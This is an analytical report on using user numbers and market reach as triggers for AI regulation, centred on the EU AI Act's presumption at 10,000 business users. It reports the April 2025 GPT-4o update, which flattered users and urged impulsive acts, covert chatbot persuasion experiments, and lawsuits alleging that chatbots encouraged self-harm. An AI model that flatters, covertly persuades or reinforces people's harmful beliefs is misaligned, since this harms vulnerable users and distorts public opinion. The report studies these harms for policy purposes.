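# User numbers, market impact and scale of deployment as triggers for AI regulation

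## What a user-based trigger is and how it differs from a compute threshold

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often set a light baseline of duties and add heavier ones, such as risk assessments and incident reports, for a smaller group of models or companies. The usual test for who belongs in that group is a threshold, which is a fixed value of some measured quantity above which the extra duties apply. Regulatory thresholds are much older than AI. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and American businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties. Both examples come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of California's governor.

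Legislators have mostly based AI thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. A reach trigger instead imposes duties when a released model, or a service built on it, passes a set number of users, business customers or something similar. Reach here means the number of people or businesses that use the model or service directly, by giving it input and getting a response.

### Compute thresholds

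Training a model means running data through it while a computer adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers count the arithmetic this requires in floating-point operations, or FLOP. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 of the chips a week. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for such a run would cost about $7 million, using a rental price they admit is optimistic.

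The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into products. Above it, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk tied to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also formally designate a model below the threshold, which makes it subject to the same duties. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline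 with updates to October 2026.

Legislators like compute thresholds mainly because a developer knows early how much compute it will use. Training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the Commission guidelines that PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. The Act can therefore require notice within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose setting that moment at the developer's commitment of the resources. Early notice matters for duties such as guarding a model against theft during training, which are useless if they begin after training.

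The compute figure is also easy to calculate and hard to game, since a developer that cuts compute with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. A cloud company can in principle check the figure without looking inside the model, but in practice regulators rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the US or the UK.

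The same survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), identifies another weakness: the EU threshold is fixed, while the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Regulators will have to supervise many more models or raise the threshold, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, also concludes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

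Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but all of these links are imprecise. They would use the threshold only as a first filter. The AI Act's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, likewise treats compute as one of several approximations of capability. Training compute is also fixed before a model has any customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that none of them covers inference, the running of a model after training. Such a rule treats two models trained with the same amount of compute identically, even if one has a thousand users and the other has a hundred million.

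### Users, customers and market presence

Rules based on use fall into three groups. The first counts end users, the people who use a service directly. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The second counts business customers, typically firms that build a model into their own products or work. One provision of the AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high market impact once it reaches 10,000 registered business users.

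The third family measures market presence, for instance through a company's revenue. Revenue is easy to find in audited accounts, but it is only a rough proxy for reach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against generic measures of company size because a small firm can build a highly influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a large company from another industry may exceed the threshold when it has barely started to experiment with AI.

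Some laws set no user threshold and cover any service offered to the public. China's rules for public-facing AI services are the main example. The AI Act's baseline for general-purpose models is similar. Its duties on documentation and copyright apply regardless of user numbers and begin when a developer first makes such a model available in the EU, whether by download, in an app, through a cloud service or through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to a model).

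### A formula for expected harm

The case for counting users rests on a multiplication:

**expected harm = users × uses per user × chance of harm per use × severity**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people each use a chatbot 100 times a year and that one use in a million has a bad outcome. That makes 5,000 bad outcomes a year. A model with 500 users and the same usage and error rates would produce one every twenty years, and each would have to be 100,000 times worse for the two models to do equal harm.

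Capability mainly raises the last term, because a more capable model can do worse things, such as help someone attack a power grid. Reach multiplies all the other terms. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) build their case on this difference in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They worry mainly about bias. A model that leans slightly to one side of a political question has almost no effect in one conversation, but possibly a large one across millions. This harm requires neither a frontier model nor malicious users. They concede that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, but they think harms of this sort are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely and how severe the dangers from frontier capabilities are.

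The terms affect one another. More capable models attract more users, who trust them with more important work, but the models may also make fewer mistakes per use. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Severity also depends on the setting, since the same error matters more in a hospital than in a homework app, and a user count alone doesn't show where a model is used.

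Heim and Koessler expect user numbers to track accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but not the risk that a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Nor do they expect user numbers to track the risk that someone steals a model before release, when it has no users.

The formula also assumes that harms add up one use at a time, but some don't. When many institutions rely on one model, they make the same mistakes together. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the concern in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains, the errors become perfectly correlated, so the benefit of having several independent decision-makers disappears. Correlation by itself doesn't change the expected number of errors. If each of a thousand lenders wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, the average is the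 same whether or not they share a model, but with a shared model they all wrongly reject the same people. The formula underestimates the harm when clustered errors do more damage than the same number spread out. An outage is a simpler case, because a pupil whose tutoring app fails can switch to another only if it runs on a different model.

Researchers disagree about how bad the bunching is. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work from 2022 to support the idea that systems with shared components tend to shut out the same people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that in hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. If two firms hire in turn from three candidates and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless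 in both cases. With a shared algorithm, this happens under 2 of the 6 possible rankings, and with separate algorithms, under 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings.

They find another objection stronger, which is that a varied set of algorithms pools more information and gives unfamiliar candidates a better chance, though a single system that combined many algorithms might recover this benefit. Their reply on exclusion seems right for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. There is no similar limit on how many people can take the same wrong advice from a chatbot.

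### From developer to end user

Several parties are usually involved in bringing a model to its users. The developer trains the model, and a host makes it available through an app or an API. Another company builds a product on the model, called a downstream application, and the end user is the person who uses that product. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its models, hosts them and runs ChatGPT. Often, though, different companies fill them. The hosting company Replicate offers Meta's Llama models, and Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude.

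The user count can differ at every link in the supply chain. For example, a developer might publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A cloud company downloads it once and sells access to 400 business customers, including a tutoring firm with two million pupils. The developer would correctly count one download, the cloud company 400 customers, and the tutoring firm two million users. The pupils may not know which model is answering them.

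Röttger and colleagues therefore warn that a count of API customers probably understates a model's reach, sometimes substantially and by an amount that is hard to estimate. Adding up the counts from every link overstates reach, because one person may use the same model through two products, but they expect this error to be negligible. It also matters whether a law counts users of a model or users of a service, because one model can be built into hundreds of services and a chatbot can switch between several models without any notice to its users.

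Developers have disclosed little about the downstream impact of their models. It was the worst area in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, with an average of 15%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore suggests getting data from model hosts, which can count downloads, queries or users even when the developer can't.

### Who counts as a user

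The word "user" has at least three meanings in these rules, including registered user and monthly active user. A registered user is someone with an account. Registered users are easy to count, but the total includes people who signed up and never came back, and leaves out anyone who uses the service without logging in. A monthly active user is someone who used the service during the month, which is closer to what most people mean by "user". Counting monthly active users requires deciding how much activity is enough and finding some way to recognise people who have no account.

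The widest count includes anyone exposed to AI output, such as someone who reads an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger and colleagues leave exposure out because including it would mean that nearly every internet user counts as reached by every major model. That is sensible for a count that has to tell models apart, but it misses people affected by how others use a model. When an employer screens applications with a model, the employer is a user and the rejected applicant is not, so the count excludes the applicants affected by monoculture in hiring, where many employers rely on the same model.

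Researchers also disagree about how hard it is to count users. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes usage statistics as a good measure of risk that may be difficult to obtain. Heim and Koessler, in a ranking they call a first pass, rate the number of users as easy to measure:

| Feature | Training compute | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | High for some risks, low for others |
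| Ease of measurement | High | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | High |
| Measurable before development | Yes | No |
| Measurable before deployment | Yes | Sometimes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | High | Medium |
| How often the threshold needs updating | Medium | High |

Both views are probably right, but for different parties. A host can count users from its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, and neither can a regulator unless the host hands over the figures. This dependence on the host is a weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, which resulted in widespread "null compliance".

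## Mental-health and persuasion harms: low rates across many users

A company that hosts a chatbot can use its logs to count users and to study what they say. OpenAI did this for mental health in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

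Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. 0.15% of that number is 1.2 million people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and the same percentage would be 1.8 million people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
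|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is an extrapolation from older rates, which may no longer hold because both the model and its users have changed. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer ones. The 1.2 billion figure is a company-wide total, so it may include people who don't use ChatGPT. Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several of these signs.

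To estimate these rates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review them, and flagged matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. Small errors matter a lot when measuring something this rare. If 0.10% of users were really planning suicide, and the system found 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI says it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it doesn't publish its rate of false alarms or missed cases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

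The estimates count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. To estimate how many it harmed, a regulator would need to know how often ChatGPT gives people in distress bad answers. OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but doesn't say how common they were before or after. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time, which would mean more than 100,000 people a week. That 9% appears to come from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and the company says error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so the real number could be far lower.

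### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, a change in a model's behaviour reached a huge number of people at once. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.) OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

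About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was live for about four days, so probably hundreds of millions of them used it, though OpenAI gave no figure.

OpenAI made the update by further training an existing model. This included reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked fine alone but that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

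None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A trial with a small number of real users measured whether people liked the model's answers, and the results were good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial had gone well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

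A small trial with better measures could still have missed the most serious effects. At a rate of 0.07%, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania, which is too few to tell whether an update makes them worse. Regulators couldn't have spotted the risk from training compute either, because an update like this takes little computation compared with the original training run. A user count indicates how many people a bad update will reach, and therefore how much testing an update should get, although it wouldn't have predicted the flattery.

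### Political persuasion

Persuasion could have a small effect on each person but a large one on the public, as the Joint Research Centre study argues about political bias. Researchers can measure persuasion in randomised experiments, so the evidence is much better than it is for mental-health harms.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Across the versions tested, they moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. The researchers followed up one of the three experiments a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

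Larger models were more persuasive, but the way developers tuned them mattered more. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to persuasiveness, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. Among models tuned by the companies that developed them, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce less accurate claims.

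Hackenburg and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model whose training compute was about a thirteenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. At each turn they generated at least 12 possible replies and had a second model pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with limited computing resources could build very persuasive systems. That's somewhat too strong, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on some 56,000 conversations. Still, a compute threshold like the EU's would not have covered Llama 3.1-8B.

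All of these participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, which people rarely do otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to normal use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

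Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention of it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations suggested more opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their opinions shifted no further. Passing remarks are probably also less persuasive than long arguments.

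Even a one-point shift looks serious across a large electorate, since one point among 50 million voters is 500,000 people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. However, their margin of error runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so the true total could be zero or nearly two million. The 500,000 figure also depends on every conversation pushing voters the same way, as would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to do so. If the direction varied between conversations, many of the effects would cancel out. A company that gave such instructions could also lose users, because participants in the secret-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

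### Cause and comparison

Velez and colleagues could measure an effect because they randomly assigned people to chatbots, but OpenAI's mental-health figures have no comparison group. Among 800 million people, many will be thinking about suicide in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, as OpenAI itself points out. The rates would be evidence of harm if they were higher than among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Even then, ChatGPT might not be the cause, since people who are lonely or ill may be more likely to use a chatbot.

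Counts of patients don't show whether chatbots caused their illness. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, describes a study of cases in which chatbots seem to have reinforced patients' distorted beliefs. At one large medical centre, 61% of these cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The chatbots may have helped bring on the illness, or people who were already falling ill may have started to confide in chatbots.

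A second problem is that a service can do a lot of harm in total and still be safer than whatever people would use instead. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1.8 million people who show signs of suicidal planning use ChatGPT each week and one in 1,000 of them gets a harmful answer, while 10,000 such people use an online forum and one in 100 does. ChatGPT then harms 1,800 people a week and the forum harms 100. If ChatGPT turned away its 1.8 million users in this group and they all went to the forum, the total would rise to about 18,000.

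So a law that restricted ChatGPT because of the total harm it does could make things worse. The case for requiring OpenAI to test ChatGPT's answers and report problems is much stronger, and the number of users is a good reason to start there, because halving ChatGPT's error rate would spare 900 people a week, while halving the forum's would spare 50. But the forum, which has ten times the risk per user, would probably fall below any user threshold. Small companion apps, which people use as friends or partners, could too, and China has written separate rules for companion services.

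For persuasion, the comparison with alternatives is less favourable to chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive in text conversations than elite competitive debaters, and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

### The lawsuits

Courts may produce better evidence about cause, at least where families have to prove that a chatbot contributed to a death. In August 2025 a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied responsibility. According to PolitiFact, the company said that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for self-harm.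 The argument about risk factors is the same objection about cause, applied to one person. Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot Character.AI, has also denied the claims of a parent who sued it in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son.

More private suits followed, and a court has joined some of them into one proceeding in California. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge.

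State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Because the consumer-protection claims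 rest partly on what OpenAI told its customers, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but 2% of a million teenage users would be 20,000.

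In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which is meant to alert parents to dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that outside testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, but no alerts arrived. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that excluding teenagers until adulthood would leave them unprepared for a technology they will need.

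The states' allegations were still untested in court in mid-October and could be settled. Levy reported that Meta settled claims by nearly every state in August 2026, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Those measures bind only Meta. States can bring such suits against companies regardless of their size or user numbers, but usually only after people have been hurt.

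## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10,000 business users

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can impose testing and reporting duties on a model's developer before anyone gets hurt, and the number of users is one of the grounds for doing so. The Act mentions one specific figure, 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which has a much weaker legal effect than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

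### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Article 51(1) sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk". Point (a) covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or beat the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

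Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A large user count alone probably wouldn't meet that test, so a designation based on reach would more likely start with the Commission.

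Annex XIII of the EU AI Act has seven criteria, and the Commission must take all of them into account:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the size or quality of the training data
- (c) the training compute, or a stand-in such as cost or energy use
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) results on benchmarks and other tests of capability, including how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can use
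- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach
- (g) the number of registered end users

The first five describe the model and how its developer trained it. Only the last two concern its users.

### What the Act presumes at 10,000

The figure appears in criterion (f), which requires the Commission to presume a high market impact once the model has been "made available to" 10,000 or more registered business users in the EU. The Commission still has to weigh the other six criteria, conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and issue a decision. Until it does, the developer has no extra duties, however many business users the model has.

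The developer doesn't have to report the number either. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold, or if it has modified a high-impact model with enough compute to cross a separate threshold for modifications.

| | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 registered business users |
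|---|---|---|
| What the Act presumes | High-impact capabilities | High market impact due to reach |
| Must the developer notify the Commission? | Yes, within two weeks | No |
| Does the model gain systemic-risk status? | Yes, unless the Commission accepts the developer's rebuttal | Only if the Commission designates it |
| When the extra duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the developer of its decision |

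The last row matters for enforcement. If a developer crosses the compute threshold without telling the Commission, the Commission can designate the model later, fine the developer for failing to notify it, and treat the duties as having applied since the day the threshold was crossed. A designation based on reach isn't retroactive in this way.

Designation is also slow to undo. A developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. In the Joint Research Centre's study of reach, Röttger and colleagues say that a status based on user numbers would need to be reassessed regularly, perhaps monthly, because models gain and lose users quickly.

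### How little "made available to" requires

Suppose a developer runs an API that any business can sign up for with an email address and a payment card. In the EU, 12,000 businesses have registered, many of them just to try it, and 700 sent a request last month. The developer then adds a small new text model that every account holder can use. On a plain reading, the developer has made that model available to 12,000 registered business users before any of them has tried it. Every other model on the API also passes the 10,000 threshold, including old ones that nobody uses any more.

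The Act's general definitions support this reading. The European Commission explains that making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, whether paid or free, and that an API is one way to do so. The definition doesn't require anyone to use the model. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant online companies, also has a threshold of 10,000 business users, but it counts only active ones.

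The Commission could count only customers who have sent a request to the model in question, though the Act's wording doesn't easily support that narrower reading. It would also have to decide what a "registered business user" is, because the Act doesn't define the term. A freelancer might count as a business, and a company with ten accounts might count once or ten times.

The same wording can also exclude widely used models from the presumption. A chatbot with 40 million registered consumers in the EU and no business accounts would not trigger it. Those consumers would count under criterion (g), but that criterion has no threshold or presumption, so the Commission would have to judge whether the number is high. Criterion (g) also leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account. An open-weight model that anyone can download without registering would probably not trigger the presumption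 either, even if thousands of companies run it.

Setting a figure only for business users can be defended, because each one may build a product with many users of its own, like the tutoring firm with two million pupils. But a threshold of 10,000 accounts is a poor measure of that reach, because a dormant account counts as much as the tutoring firm.

### Whether reach alone is enough

The main legal dispute is whether the Commission could designate a widely used model with ordinary capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests the Commission couldn't. Under Recital 111, however, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

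The argument for requiring high capabilities starts from the fact that articles are binding, while recitals explain them. The EU's Court of Justice has long refused to let a recital override an article. Article 3(65) mentions reach only as one way that a risk from high-impact capabilities can affect the market, and Recital 111 itself starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Commission takes a similar line in its guidelines, which let a developer rebut the compute presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. If a model above the compute threshold can avoid the presumption on that ground, it's hard to see why a weaker model below the threshold should present systemic risk just because it has many business users.

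The opposing argument relies on Article 51(1)(b), which is as binding as the definition and covers models with equivalent "capabilities or an impact". If a model needed high-impact capabilities to qualify, it would already qualify under point (a), and the words "or an impact" would add nothing. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. Point (b) would still let the Commission designate a model that reached frontier capabilities with unusually little compute, but the word "capabilities" already covers that case.

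The Commission's guidelines also give this side some support. After the Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model doesn't belong in the class, it can still designate the same model under Annex XIII. That would make little sense if a lack of high-impact capabilities always ruled out systemic risk. The power might instead be meant for models whose capabilities later improve, although the guidelines have a separate procedure for changed facts.

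The second reading fits Article 51 better, but it doesn't make user numbers sufficient in every case. The Commission has to take all seven criteria into account, and Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment". A designation would be easiest to defend for a model somewhat behind the frontier, with a very large number of users as the deciding factor. If the Commission designated a weak model with 10,000 business accounts and little else to support designation, the developer would have a good chance of overturning the decision in court.

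Röttger and colleagues are similarly cautious. They propose reach as one criterion among others and conclude that this may have a legal basis. They cite Article 3(65), but don't explain how a model without high-impact capabilities would meet the first part of the definition. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer, and it may not be able to until the Commission designates a model for its reach and the developer sues.

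The Commission could also try to write user numbers into the rules. It can amend Annex XIII, and it can separately adjust the compute threshold and add other indicators of high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 allows those indicators to take into account "the number of users it may affect". This would give developers more notice than a surprise designation, but it wouldn't remove the conflict with Article 3(65), which the Commission can't amend by itself.

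If the Commission designated models for their reach, it could include some well below the compute threshold for systemic risk, but only general-purpose models. Its rough guide for those is training compute above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of that threshold. The training compute of Llama 3.1-8B, the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, falls between the two.

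### Whether the duties fit the harm

Article 55 sets the extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The testing must include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Legislators designed these duties mainly with frontier capabilities in mind, and some suit widely used models better than others.

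Testing and risk assessment suit problems such as political slant, flattery and bad answers to people in distress, which developers can test for much as they test for dangerous knowledge. The duties also continue after release. The Commission treats any further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, and it expects risk assessment throughout, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The duties would therefore cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, though they began to apply only that August. Even under these duties, OpenAI might still have missed the problem if it hadn't thought to test for flattery.

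Incident reporting works when the harm is a specific event, such as a death after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, although the developer may dispute the cause. It works badly for persuasion and bias. If a model shifts the political views of millions of people slightly in one direction, there is no particular event to report.

Protecting models against theft does little to prevent these harms, because a thief gains little from an ordinary model and nothing from one that anyone can download. Röttger and colleagues agree that this duty and adversarial testing mostly address frontier capabilities, but they think most of the other duties are general enough to cover harms from wide use. They also list three drawbacks: more developers would have to comply, the regulator would need expertise in social harms as well as security, and attention might shift away from what some people consider the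 most serious risks.

Two problems would remain after designation. The argument over Article 3(65) would return, because the duty to reduce risk covers "systemic risks", and the developer of an ordinary but popular model could claim that its model poses none. The duties also fall on the model's developer, while another company may have built the app and may make some of the decisions that matter most for users, such as age limits and standing instructions.

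### User numbers in the Code of Practice

Many of the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Röttger and colleagues examined its third draft and found that reach played a minor part. The draft listed four types of risk for every developer in the class to assess, all tied to frontier capabilities, and its drafters had deliberately narrowed that list. Risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination were in a secondary list for possible consideration, and the numbers of business users and end users appeared in an appendix among the factors that can create systemic risk.

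The final Code, published in July 2025, didn't change this much. Its four specified risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Code still lists user numbers among the possible sources of risk and says that some risks grow with a model's reach. But no duty starts at a particular number of users, and a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

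Harmful manipulation comes closest to the harms that worry Röttger and colleagues. But it concerns the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, which better describes a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to campaign than a model that picked up a slant from its training data. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. These could cover mental-health harms and bias, but much depends on the developer's judgement.

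### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the 10,000 figure was still in force, but the Commission did not appear to have announced any designation based on reach, or any designation of a model below the compute threshold. It also did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the criteria unchanged, along with the rest of Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII. It did make the user count in another law, the Digital Services Act, matter for AI supervision. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under that law. This changes who supervises a system such as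 a chatbot but doesn't give the underlying model systemic-risk status.

The Commission also kept its power to amend Annex XIII, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. It could, for example, give criterion (g) a figure or count active business users instead of registered ones. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, would have three months to object. The Commission does not appear to have made any such change so far.

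The Commission's guidelines on classification still contain no method for counting business users and no figure for end users, although the Commission took advice from the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, which included Röttger and colleagues. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission can revise them.

The Commission has begun enforcing the rest of the system. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

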